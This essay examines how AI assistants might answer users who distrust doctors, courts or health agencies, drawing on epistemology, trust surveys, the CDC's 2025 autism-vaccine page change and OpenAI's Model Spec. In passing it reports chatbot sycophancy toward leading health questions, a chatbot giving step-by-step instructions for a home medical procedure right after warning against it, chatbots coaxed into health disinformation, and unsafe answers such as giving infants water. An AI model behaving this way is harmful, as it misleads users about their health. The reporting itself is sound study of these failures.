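# How AI assistants should respond when users distrust doctors, courts or scientists

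## Trust, distrust and the choices open to an assistant

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer questions in ordinary language. People now ask them about matters they used to take to a doctor, a lawyer or a public agency. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says "hundreds of millions of people" ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, in a statement that Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg quote in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*.

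Some users tell an assistant that they do not believe the institution that would normally answer their question. Institutional distrust is the belief that an institution's word is unreliable because the institution is incompetent, dishonest or hostile to one's interests. If the assistant repeats the official position, these users may stop listening, but dropping that position may mislead them.

Three users will serve as test cases. A parent distrusts the national health agency's advice on vaccines and asks whether to have a child vaccinated. A patient who distrusts psychiatry wants to stop taking an antidepressant at once. A tenant calls the local court corrupt and plans to ignore a summons. The parent is deciding for someone else, and the patient mostly for themselves. The court will deal with the tenant's case even if the tenant doesn't turn up.

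### Why people depend on experts at all

The philosopher John Hardwig explained in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) why "do your own research", common advice to people in the parent's position, cannot work as a general policy. He lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, and in some fields he lacks the mathematics to read it. Epistemic dependence is having to rely on others' knowledge because one cannot check a claim oneself.

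Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe a claim by having good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, and in particular about whether the expert has carried out the long inquiry that the question needs. The layperson may be unable to follow the expert's own reasons at all. Anyone who denies that such a belief is rational must accept the odd conclusion that people become less rational as their culture learns more, since each of them holds a smaller share of the evidence.

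Outside their own specialty, experts have to trust other people's knowledge, just as everyone else does. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig argues that a patient who suspects a doctor of incompetence would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm it. Asking other doctors helps, but the patient then depends on them too. He concludes that even a patient who has received conflicting medical opinions should not read up on the problem and then make a diagnosis.

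All three users could appeal to an exception. A layperson may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, is covering for colleagues or has given in to pressure from the field. Hardwig thinks such charges matter more coming from a layperson than from a fellow expert, because the fellow expert can test the argument on its merits and need not care much about who is making it. Hardwig's account therefore allows a user to object that drug companies have bought the agency. Whether they have is a factual question about the agency.

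Distrust is warranted when it fits the institution's actual record and incentives on the question at hand. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, say that low trust may be warranted in some situations, and point to scientists' unethical experiments on non-white people, which have made some populations less willing to take part in research. That history is a good reason to ask hard questions before joining a trial, but a much weaker reason to doubt a dosage that several countries' regulators have checked.

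### Trusting and merely relying

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how people react when it fails. People rely on alarm clocks and are disappointed when one fails, but it would be strange to feel wronged by it. Trust, she wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*). *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes later writers for mostly keeping the idea of betrayal and forgetting the milder idea of being let down. The milder idea is worth keeping, because plenty of patients feel that a doctor let them down without thinking that the doctor betrayed them.

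Philosophers disagree about what turns reliance into trust. Baier thought it was an expectation of goodwill. Katherine Hawley thought it was a belief that the other person has a commitment to do something and will meet it, whatever their motive. In most accounts, the person who trusts counts on the other to be both competent and willing.

Distrust is likewise more than a decision not to rely on someone. In Hawley's example, a person avoids asking a colleague for help because the colleague is very busy, and nobody should take offence. Distrusting the colleague would mean expecting them to fail at something they ought to do. A person may also neither trust nor distrust someone, such as a stranger.

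These distinctions affect which problem an assistant should help with. A patient who has given up on a psychiatrist because the next appointment is four months away has stopped relying on psychiatry and may need a quicker route to a prescriber. A patient who thinks psychiatrists prescribe to please drug companies is making an accusation, which a leaflet about how well the drug works does not address. Both problems can occur together. Robert Shpiner, an intensive-care physician at UCLA, argues in Patient Care Online's *Patient AI Use and the Decline of Physician Trust* that clinics build or break trust through things as mundane as how fast they answer a message. He also describes families who now greet him with the claim that the hospital just wants to save money, a doubt about the hospital's motives that has little to do with his skill as a doctor.

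A survey by Cologna and colleagues also found more confidence in scientists' competence than in their honesty, goodwill or openness. Of the respondents, 78% thought scientists qualified to do high-impact research, but only 57% thought most scientists honest, 56% thought them concerned about people's well-being, and 42% thought they pay attention to others' views. Most of the remainder chose the middle of the scale, so more were unsure than distrustful.

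### Four things a user may be rejecting

A user who says "I don't trust them" may be rejecting a finding, the institution that reports it, the policy that institution recommends, or the values behind the policy.

In the parent's case, the finding might be that a vaccine does not cause a certain illness, and the body is the health agency. The policy might be a rule that children need the vaccine to attend school. The values behind it might include the view that a family should accept a very small risk to its own child to protect other people's children. A parent can accept the finding and oppose the school rule without contradiction. A parent can also dismiss the agency but believe the same finding when a family doctor states it.

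That last combination is common. Richman, Schwartz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Vaccine Hesitancy, Structural Barriers, and Trust in Vaccine Information*, ran 12 focus groups with 119 people in rural North Carolina, most of them Black and many on low incomes. Participants put healthcare providers among the sources they trusted most and ranked the government and the media last. Several also distinguished between vaccines. One had given the next generation the usual childhood shots with "no problem" but doubted the Covid vaccines because they had arrived so quickly. Such a person does not reject vaccination, and an assistant that answered as if they did would not address their doubt.

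People can trust one group within an institution more than another. The polling firm SSRS, in *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders*, describes a February 2026 survey of 1,650 adults. According to a summary by the Partnership to End Addiction, about two-thirds had confidence in the agencies' career scientists, while about 4 in 10 had confidence in the politically appointed health officials named in the survey.

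Values may be the largest of the four. Researchers at King's College London and the charity Sense about Science surveyed 4,262 UK adults and concluded that trust in scientists depends less on judgements of expertise than on whether people feel scientists are "on the side of people like them", according to Research Agenda's *Data* (2026). Among people with low trust, 40% thought scientists care more about social and political causes than about scientific progress, compared with 10% of people with high trust. Trust also varied by employer. While 63% of the public gave scientists in general a high trust rating, only 42% did so for government scientists and 34% for those in private companies.

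The same distinctions apply to the tenant, who may dispute the landlord's figure for unpaid rent, believe that the judge favours landlords, object to the eviction rules, or think that the law ranks property above a family's home. These complaints call for different replies, and an assistant can usually find out which one the tenant has by asking.

### The same statement, three listeners

Simple arithmetic shows how much a listener's view of the source can matter. Suppose a health agency announces that a treatment is safe. Three people hear the announcement, and each had previously put the chance that the treatment is safe at 0.30. They differ only in how they think the agency behaves.

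The first listener believes that the agency says "safe" 95% of the time when a treatment is safe and 10% of the time when it is not. Picture 1,000 treatments, of which 300 are safe. This listener expects the agency to call 285 of the safe ones safe, along with 70 of the other 700. That makes 355 announcements, of which 285 are correct, so the listener's belief rises to 285/355, or about 0.80. The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is

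$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{"safe"}) = \frac{0.30 \times a}{0.30 \times a + 0.70 \times b}$$

where *a* is how often the listener thinks the agency says "safe" about safe treatments, and *b* how often about unsafe ones.

The second listener thinks the agency would reassure the public almost regardless of whether the treatment is safe (*a* = 95%, *b* = 90%). The third thinks the agency is actively misleading and more likely to promote an unsafe treatment than a safe one (*a* = 60%, *b* = 90%). The last column gives each listener's belief if the agency declines to call the treatment safe.

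| Listener | *a* | *b* | Belief after "safe" | Belief if the agency will not say "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the agency | 95% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Thinks it always reassures | 95% | 90% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Thinks it misleads | 60% | 90% | 0.22 | 0.63 |

None of the three listeners has made an error in reasoning. The announcement raises the first listener's belief by 50 points and the second's by one, and it makes the third more worried than before. They disagree about *a* and *b*, which are factual claims about the agency. Those claims can be badly wrong, and people may settle on them through motivated reasoning, weighing evidence to reach the conclusion they want. But as long as the second listener holds them, repeating "safe" more firmly will achieve almost nothing. An admission of risk would lower that listener's belief from 0.30 to 0.18, a much larger change than any reassurance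 would produce.

Additional sources should make a listener more confident only if they are independent. If a second body with the same record as the first listener's agency assessed the treatment independently and also called it safe, that listener's confidence would rise from 0.80 to about 0.97. If the second body simply copied the first, it should stay at 0.80. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* defends the general principle that when one could have predicted with certainty that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as the belief of one of them alone. A user who thinks that all medical bodies follow one another will therefore count ten endorsements as one, and may well treat an assistant that recites the agency's position as another copy.

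The calculation treats an expert's word as evidence for what the expert says. Hardwig denied this, holding that a layperson has evidence only that the expert knows what they are talking about. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) objected that this creates a problem for Hardwig's own account of science, because scientists take most of their premises from other scientists and so would also lack evidence for much of what they tell the public. Almassi seems right, but the dispute matters little here, since on either view the layperson's belief is only as good as their grounds for thinking the expert reliable.

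### Where trust is high and where it has fallen

Cologna and colleagues put the same questions to 71,922 people in 68 countries between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. These results do not fit the claim that trust in science has generally collapsed.

A newer survey by the research charity Wellcome (2026), covering more than 140,000 people in 140 countries, shows a decline in trust. Salisbury's *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling* reports that 72% of people now have at least some trust in science, compared with 80% in 2020 and 77% in 2018. The share with little or no trust went from 13% to 19%. Trust also varies widely by country. Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026) puts the share of people who trust science "a lot" at 67.9% in Spain and 5.8% in Togo. Wellcome asked about science and Cologna's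 team about scientists, so the two surveys do not form a single trend.

Ignorance explains less of this distrust than one might expect. Cologna's team found only a tiny link between a university education and trust, and no credible evidence that people in countries with better science literacy trust scientists more. In the Wellcome data, people who felt comfortable on their income were about twice as likely to trust science "a lot" as people who were struggling (39% against 20%).

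Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026) found in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* that 77% of US adults were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's interest, down from 87% in April 2020 but up from a low of 73% in 2023. The figure was 90% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans. Confidence in medical scientists fell from 89% to 79% between April 2020 and October 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share with "a great deal" of confidence fell further, from 43% to 29%, while the share with "a fair amount" rose from 46% to 50%. *The surprising truth about trust in science* shows a similar pattern over a longer period. For 50 years, more than 80% of Americans had at least some confidence in the scientific community, and the share with a great deal of confidence dropped sharply in 2022.

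Trust in government health agencies has fallen more. For the three main US agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, it fell from 74–76% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 and 60–62% in 2026, according to a summary by the Partnership to End Addiction. Mogensen (2026) reports in *Americans' trust in the CDC has plummeted since 2025, new poll finds* that only 12% of Americans in a June 2026 poll trusted the CDC's recommendations "a great deal".

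Much of the change in trust follows politics. AP-NORC (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, a period in which control of the government changed hands, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in federal agencies' information rose from 26% to 49%, while among Democrats it fell from 72% to 41%. These numbers alone don't show whether either group was responding to real changes in the agencies' work or only to who was in charge. They do undercut the stereotype that a parent who distrusts the agency's vaccine advice must be hostile to vaccines. Shpiner complains that federal health officials have themselves begun to reopen settled questions about vaccines, so in late 2026 such a parent may think the advice too favourable to vaccines or too hostile to them, and an assistant that guesses which has a fair chance of being wrong.

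People's trust in doctors depends heavily on which doctors they are asked about. Shpiner's interviewer cites a survey across all 50 US states in which 71.5% of adults trusted physicians and hospitals "a lot" in April 2020, but only 40.1% did by January 2024. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that people's confidence in their own provider has stayed high while confidence in US healthcare institutions has declined. A patient who distrusts psychiatry may still listen to a family doctor.

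Distrust of courts is part of a wider slump in confidence in institutions. Saad (2026), in *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, reports that Americans' average confidence in their national institutions was below 30% for the fifth year running. This average is a rough guide to how a tenant sees the local housing court, because a single bad hearing, their own or a neighbour's, may affect their view more than anything in national politics.

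### Four positions

People who have stopped listening to an institution may still listen to an assistant. In an experiment by Landrum and colleagues, people more sceptical of medicine rated an "AI nurse" as more competent and a human nurse as less competent. There are four main views on what an assistant should do with such people's attention.

- Deference: adopt the institution's position because it is the institution's position.
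- Neutrality: present the competing views without saying which is right.
- Independent judgement: state what the evidence supports, with fitting confidence, whether or not the institution agrees.
- Mediation: help the user and the institution deal with each other, by examining the grievance, explaining the institution's reasons and finding routes the user can accept.

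## The case for deferring to the institution

The best argument for deference is that laypeople who weigh the evidence themselves will probably be wrong more often than those who follow experts. An assistant that encourages users to weigh the evidence themselves may therefore leave them worse off.

### Why checking the expert can make a person less accurate

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a political authority is legitimate when people would do better by following its directives than by working out for themselves what they have most reason to do. He held that the directive should then replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them, which he called pre-emption. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief. She holds that if someone conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth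 by believing what an expert believes than by working it out themselves, the expert's belief should replace their own reasons on the question.

Patients can get more answers right by deferring to a doctor, even when they have reasons of their own to disagree. Suppose a doctor is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions of a certain kind, a patient who reads up on them is right on 65%, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 questions they will disagree about 380 times. The doctor will be right in 315 of those disagreements and the patient in 65. A patient who always follows the doctor gets 900 answers right, while one who overrules the doctor in a random half of the disagreements gets 775. Overruling helps only if the patient can tell which disagreements to pick. If the patient overrules the doctor whenever they feel certain, that feeling has to be nearly five times as likely when the patient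 is right as when the doctor is.

Sometimes people do have a signal that good, such as when a patient notices that the doctor is reading from someone else's chart. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who has fully replaced their own reasons with an authority's has no way to notice when the authority says something outrageous. Her objection seems correct, and it makes pre-emption more plausible as a policy for ordinary disagreements than as a rule without exceptions.

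Neil Levy, another philosopher, defends deference in *Do Your Own Research!* (2022), whose title is the slogan he opposes. He argues that lay research on expert topics tends to deprive people of knowledge they would have had by accepting expert testimony. He thinks they can still explore a subject to understand it, as long as they don't expect to confirm or overturn the expert view. An assistant could support that kind of reading by explaining to the parent how researchers test for a link between a vaccine and an illness, without asking the parent to judge the studies.

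In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), Levy adds that people who reject expert findings often reason much as everyone else does, by relying on sources that seem trustworthy to them, but the sources around them are bad. If he is right, an assistant that millions of people consult is part of the information environment, and its developer has some responsibility for what it adds.

### What a doctor knows that an assistant does not

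The argument so far compares laypeople with experts, but an assistant is not much like a layperson, because its training covers far more medical writing than any patient could read. The question under Raz's test is therefore whether the assistant would give better answers by following the institution than by reasoning for itself.

Defenders of deference can argue that an assistant has less information than a doctor. A doctor can listen to a chest, order a blood test, read ten years of notes and see that the patient is frightened, while an assistant usually has only a few sentences the user chose to type. Institutions can also find and correct their mistakes, even if slowly. Patients can sue doctors, licensing boards can strike them off, higher courts can reverse lower ones, and regulators can withdraw a drug when harm appears after approval. When an assistant gives bad advice in private,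 the user may be the only person who ever knows.

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often chatbots gave bad advice. The researchers gathered 222 questions about internal medicine, women's health and children's health, of the kind people type into a search engine, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" In late 2024 they entered each question, with nothing added, into the public websites of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3, which gave 888 answers. Fifteen doctors rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They marked an answer "problematic" if it fell below what a board-certified doctor in the field would write, and "unsafe" if acting on any part of it could harm the patient.

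The share of problematic answers was 21.6% for Claude, 27.5% for Gemini, 31.5% for GPT-4o and 43.2% for Llama. Claude gave unsafe answers to 5.0% of the questions, Llama to 13.1% and GPT-4o to 13.5%. Several answers recommended giving infants water, which can kill a young baby. When asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o advised watching for symptoms and calling the pediatrician. It did not check whether the object was actually a button battery, which a doctor would need to remove urgently.

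The most common fault was failing to ask questions that a doctor would have asked. This supports the claim that the assistant's main handicap is missing information, though a chatbot can also learn to ask for it. The study is limited because only one doctor rated each answer and no doctors answered the same questions for comparison. Draelos and colleagues think that doctors' rate of unsafe answers is probably far below 5%, because doctors know their patients, but the study did not measure it.

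The four models that Draelos and colleagues tested are now several generations old. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI scores against doctors' criteria, GPT-4o got 32% and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, got 60%. Draelos and colleagues note that HealthBench penalizes unsafe advice only where doctors listed it beforehand, so the higher score is better evidence of more helpful answers than of safer ones. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put questions on topics prone to misinformation to five chatbots, and two experts judged about half of the answers problematic (HealthDay, 2026). Those chatbots were barely newer than the four earlier models, and the questions were chosen to be difficult. Current models very probably do better than the chatbots in either study, so a defender of deference would be unwise to rest the case on error rates.

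A more lasting concern is that users can influence the answer. Spivey's *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice* describes an analysis of 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots by Monica Agrawal, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her team. Many users asked leading questions, such as what dose of a particular drug to take for a condition they had diagnosed themselves. Agrawal says that people like models that agree with them, so chatbots won't necessarily push back. A firm rule of deference offers some protection from this tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, called sycophancy, because arguing with a chatbot doesn't change what the institution recommends.

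These considerations support deferring to a clinician who sees the patient much more than they support deferring to a distant agency. The patient who wants to stop an antidepressant at once has a prescriber who knows the dose, how long the patient has taken it and perhaps what happened the last time they stopped. The health agency has never examined the parent's child. Its advantages are its expert panels and its records of side effects across millions of people, but an assistant can read much of what the agency publishes from these sources.

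### How developers build deference in

The most familiar form of deference is referral, in which the assistant tells the user to see a doctor or a lawyer. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (May 2024), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, directed models to inform people about medical and legal matters without giving "regulated advice", to state their limits concisely and to recommend consulting a professional. Developers can also make an assistant's web search favour government agencies and medical societies over blogs, so that the assistant sees the official position before it writes an answer.

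Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often models include a disclaimer that they are not doctors and that their answers do not replace medical advice. In early 2025 they put 500 common patient questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The only model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, added a disclaimer to 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Two of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never added one.

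Disclaimers did decline, but less smoothly than the averages suggest. Among 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash still put them on 57.2% of its answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet put them on 2.5%. Even the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was inconsistent. It added disclaimers to 80.7% of answers about mental health and 0.3% of answers about medication safety, though a question about stopping an antidepressant belongs to both categories.

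Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers about medical images with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of answers, depending on the type of image.

The researchers did not count "consult your physician" as a disclaimer, so their results show that models mostly stopped describing themselves as unqualified, but not whether they also stopped sending people to doctors. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, suspects a commercial motive, because people worry less about false medical advice and use the product more when there is no warning.

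A disclaimer does not guarantee deference. Spivey describes a conversation in which a user asked how to carry out a medical procedure at home. The chatbot warned that only professionals should do it, then gave step-by-step instructions.

### When the user does not believe the institution

Referral and official sources work best for people who already trust the institution, which these users do not. As the earlier calculation of source reliability showed, a listener who thinks the agency would call almost any treatment safe learns almost nothing when it calls this one safe. If the assistant can offer only the agency's word, the parent has little reason to keep talking to the assistant and may turn to someone who will discuss the worry but may know much less about vaccines.

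Zagzebski's version of pre-emption has particular trouble here. On her account, a person should defer because they conscientiously judge that the expert is more likely to be right. A parent who has thought about the agency and reached the opposite judgement isn't breaking her rule by refusing to defer. On Raz's version, the parent could still be wrong to refuse, since it depends on whether following the authority would in fact go better, whatever the person believes. But telling the parent that they ought to trust an agency they think is corrupt is unlikely to help, even if it is true.

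An assistant can choose which expert to cite. People who distrust the government may still trust their own doctor, as many did in Richman and colleagues' focus groups, so an assistant could refer a parent to the child's doctor without citing a government agency. This keeps the parent in touch with someone who has examined the child, but it does little for parents who also distrust doctors or can't get an appointment.

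### When the institution departs from the evidence

On 19 November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on autism and vaccines, which until then had told readers that studies had shown no link between the two. The agency now said that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link, and at the same time removed scientific reviews of vaccines from its website.

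The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed at the top with an asterisk. In a note, the agency explained that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor. Cassidy's support had been critical to confirming Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, as health secretary.

No new discovery had prompted the change. Kennedy later confirmed he had personally ordered it, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Vaccines, Autism, and a CDC That Blinked*. Five agency officials told The Washington Post that the career scientists responsible for the subject had not known about it beforehand, as KFF Health News' *CDC Loses Credibility Among Experts After Vaccine-Autism Reversal* recounts. A health department spokesman defended the new page as "gold standard, evidence-based science", as quoted in Disability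 Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025). Meanwhile, a separate CDC page for parents still included the statement that studies "continue to show no relationship between vaccines and autism", as Patient Care Online (2025) pointed out, so for a time an assistant that deferred to the CDC could have given either answer.

The new wording relies on a standard that almost no safety claim could meet. Studies can show that any effect of a vaccine on autism is smaller than a certain size, but they can't rule out an effect too small to detect. The claim that children's shoes do not cause autism would fail the same standard.

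Medical and autism organisations objected at once. Susan Kressly, then president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, told CIDRAP News that the evidence was "clear and unambiguous". Since 1998, independent researchers in seven countries have done 40 high-quality studies of the question, involving 5.6 million people. The Autism Science Foundation, the Autism Society of America and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network condemned the page. Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer that August, said she would not trust the agency's information on autism. The anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense, which Kennedy founded, celebrated the change.

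In July 2026 the agency replaced the note about Cassidy with one stating that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, but left the rest of the page unchanged, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026). Cassidy described the edit as a gesture of good faith to win his support for the nominee to lead the CDC. He supported the nominee but still called the page wrong and likely to frighten parents out of vaccinating. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism scientists, also rejected the new note, because researchers know a great deal about the causes, which are mainly genetic.

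On 10 August President Trump ordered a reduction in the vaccines recommended for children. He publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism, although Kennedy's own research programme had produced no evidence of a link after more than a year (Seitz and Armour, 2026, *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*). The order also called for splitting the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three shots, which Cassidy warned would leave more children unvaccinated (Benbrook and Cancryn, 2026, *Trump’s vaccine order is counterproductive and ‘wrong on so many levels’*).

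Many doctors have themselves stopped deferring to the CDC. John Snyder, a pediatrician in Massachusetts, relied on it for 30 years and used to send worried families to its website to back up his advice. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that he now considers the CDC "a completely unreputable source of information". Some pediatricians and health departments have begun writing their own guidance.

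How much a change like this affects a chatbot depends on where its answers come from. A model that answers from its training has learned from decades of papers and official statements finding no link, so one rewritten page has little effect. A model that searches the web and prefers official sites may find the rewritten page first, and would then give users the misinformation that this preference was meant to keep out.

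Tests from 2025 give some idea of how well chatbots resist the claim that vaccines cause autism. In an audit by Tiller and colleagues nine months before the CDC's edit, chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Later that year, researchers tried to make six consumer chatbots produce health disinformation on several subjects, including the autism claim. ChatGPT and Claude resisted every prompt, but Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini were vulnerable. Neither test included a parent's ordinary question asked after the edit, so the new page's effect on chatbots' answers is uncertain. A chatbot that kept giving the old answer after the edit was correct, but it was no longer deferring to the CDC.

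### Deferring to the wider expert community

Defenders of deference can reasonably reply that people had reason to follow the CDC because its scientists reviewed the evidence before it made a statement. When a politician bypasses those scientists, the agency's statement lacks the review that made its earlier statements worth trusting. The assistant should then defer to the wider community of experts, including pediatric societies, autism researchers and health agencies in other countries. On vaccines and autism, that community gave the same answer in December 2025 as it had in October.

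This repairs the theory but makes the assistant's job harder, because the "expert community", unlike an agency, has no official membership, and someone must decide who counts. The assistant can't rely on official appointments, because in 2025 Kennedy dismissed every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory board and his replacements included prominent vaccine sceptics. It can't rely on medical degrees either, since some opponents of vaccination have them. If it counts as experts only those who read the studies correctly, it has already judged the studies for itself.

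An assistant can look for less circular signs, such as whether researchers in different countries, with different funders, have reached the same conclusion from separate data. It can also check whether an agency that changes its position cites new evidence, and whether its own specialists took part. Philosophers have proposed more formal tests for choosing among experts. The CDC page did badly on the first two checks within days, but an assistant answering on the first evening would not have known from the page alone that the scientists had no say.

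Agreement between official bodies is weaker evidence that a claim is true, because they may be copying one another. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public flatly that Covid-19 was not airborne, and many national agencies gave similar advice. An assistant that relied on the number of agencies in agreement would have confidently given users the wrong answer.

Even so, judging whether a body followed its usual procedure takes less skill than judging forty epidemiological studies, and a determined user is less likely to talk an assistant out of that judgement. Deference to the wider community looks like the only defensible form of the position, though a strict believer in deference would have to admit that it requires the assistant to use some judgement of its own.

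### The reply to the parent

An assistant following this version would recommend vaccinating the child on the American Academy of Pediatrics schedule. It would explain that pediatricians and autism researchers in many countries have found no link between vaccines and autism. If the parent brought up the CDC page, the assistant would acknowledge it and add that Kennedy ordered the change without consulting the agency's scientists and that the academy rejects it.

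The assistant would suggest taking any remaining worry to the child's own doctor, rather than lay out the studies and invite the parent to decide between them. It would also ask whether the child has an immune disorder or has ever had a severe allergic reaction, since either can change which vaccines are suitable. This reply would probably reassure a parent who distrusts the CDC because of Kennedy, but it would give a parent who thinks pediatricians are paid off by vaccine makers little reason to believe the recommendation.

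## The case for staying neutral

An assistant could take no side instead of passing on the pediatricians' recommendation. It could explain what the agency, the pediatricians and their critics each claim, and let the parent decide. OpenAI included much of this position in its Model Spec in 2024 and has been revising it since.

### Why an assistant might keep its opinion to itself

Defenders of neutrality usually appeal to epistemic autonomy, a person's ability and right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) bars its models from steering users because "forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". A parent who vaccinates their child because a chatbot out-argued them may have made the right choice but be unable to defend it when a relative raises a new objection.

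Hardwig's point about epistemic dependence, that people rely on others for much of what they know, limits this argument. Nobody works out a vaccine's safety record alone, so an assistant that reports it takes away little of the parent's independence. The argument is much stronger when the parent is deciding what to do with the findings, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of other families.

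A second reason for neutrality is that many people use the same assistant. Suppose 1,000 advisers each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a question, and their mistakes are independent. About 100 will give bad advice, and the other 900 can contradict them. If everyone consults a single adviser with the same 10% chance of error, the average amount of bad advice is the same, but when that adviser is wrong, everyone gets bad advice and no other adviser can contradict it. In March 2020, an assistant that tried to persuade the public of the official view that Covid-19 was not airborne would have made the mistake harder to correct.

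A company also has no mandate to settle public disputes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about which instructions a model follows, but the same worry applies to the opinions a model offers. Voters can't remove OpenAI's managers, and the company has a commercial stake in some of the disputes its users ask about, including copyright and AI regulation.

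Neutrality may also keep users who distrust institutions talking to the assistant, because it isn't trying to win them over. They may then hear facts they would have rejected from those institutions. This argument is plausible, but it supports neutrality only if the assistant gives them the facts.

### How OpenAI's rules changed

The first draft of the Model Spec (OpenAI, May 2024) included the rule "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as a default, which users or developers could override. The assistant was supposed to inform users without trying to influence them, and to make them feel that it respected their opinions. If presenting the facts conflicted with the aim of not changing a user's mind, the assistant should still present them but acknowledge that the user can believe whatever they want.

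OpenAI's example was a user who believes the Earth is flat. In the preferred reply, the assistant says that some people believe this, but the scientific consensus is that the Earth is roughly a sphere. When the user insists, the assistant answers that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade the user. The reply OpenAI marked as worse called the belief a misconception contradicted by well-established evidence.

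In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI asked for feedback on this principle in particular because it was unsure what responsibility a model has to avoid reinforcing misinformation and how to determine what is factual. The flat-earth reply is harmless because very little depends on what the user believes. An assistant that gave the same reply to a parent who insists that vaccines cause autism would be dropping the subject when a child's health depends on what the parent believes.

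Another example in the draft shows how hard it is to inform people without influencing them. A user who takes fentanyl, a powerful opioid, twice a week asks whether that is bad. The preferred reply describes the risks of overdose and addiction and suggests talking to a healthcare provider, but never answers the question. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this reply "highly disingenuous" because it is a long-winded way of telling the user to stop. He thinks the model should say yes and explain why. That seems right, because the user asked for a judgement and the preferred reply conveys one while appearing not to. OpenAI conceded in the draft that information alone may influence a user, and suggested that the model act like a good employee advising a manager.

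In February 2025, OpenAI put its rules on honesty and objectivity under a new heading, "Seek the truth together". *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a balance between not steering users with an agenda and giving them critical feedback when appropriate. OpenAI also committed to "intellectual freedom", meaning that no idea is off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm.

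By October 2025, OpenAI had made its rules against steering more specific, counting manipulation, hiding relevant facts, selective emphasis and refusing to discuss controversial topics as forms of it. To guard against sycophancy, it told models not to change a factual answer to suit the user's stated opinion. Where no valid opposing view exists, the model should answer plainly, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". The model may explain that a theory has no evidence, but it should not condemn the theory wholesale or "try to persuade the user".

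Models could still argue a case on request. In one example, a user writes that taxes are bad and invites the assistant to change their mind. OpenAI wanted an argument for taxes. The reply it marked as a violation said that the user is entitled to their opinion and that the assistant isn't there to convince them. OpenAI had preferred almost the same wording for the flat-earth believer 17 months earlier, but that user hadn't asked to be persuaded.

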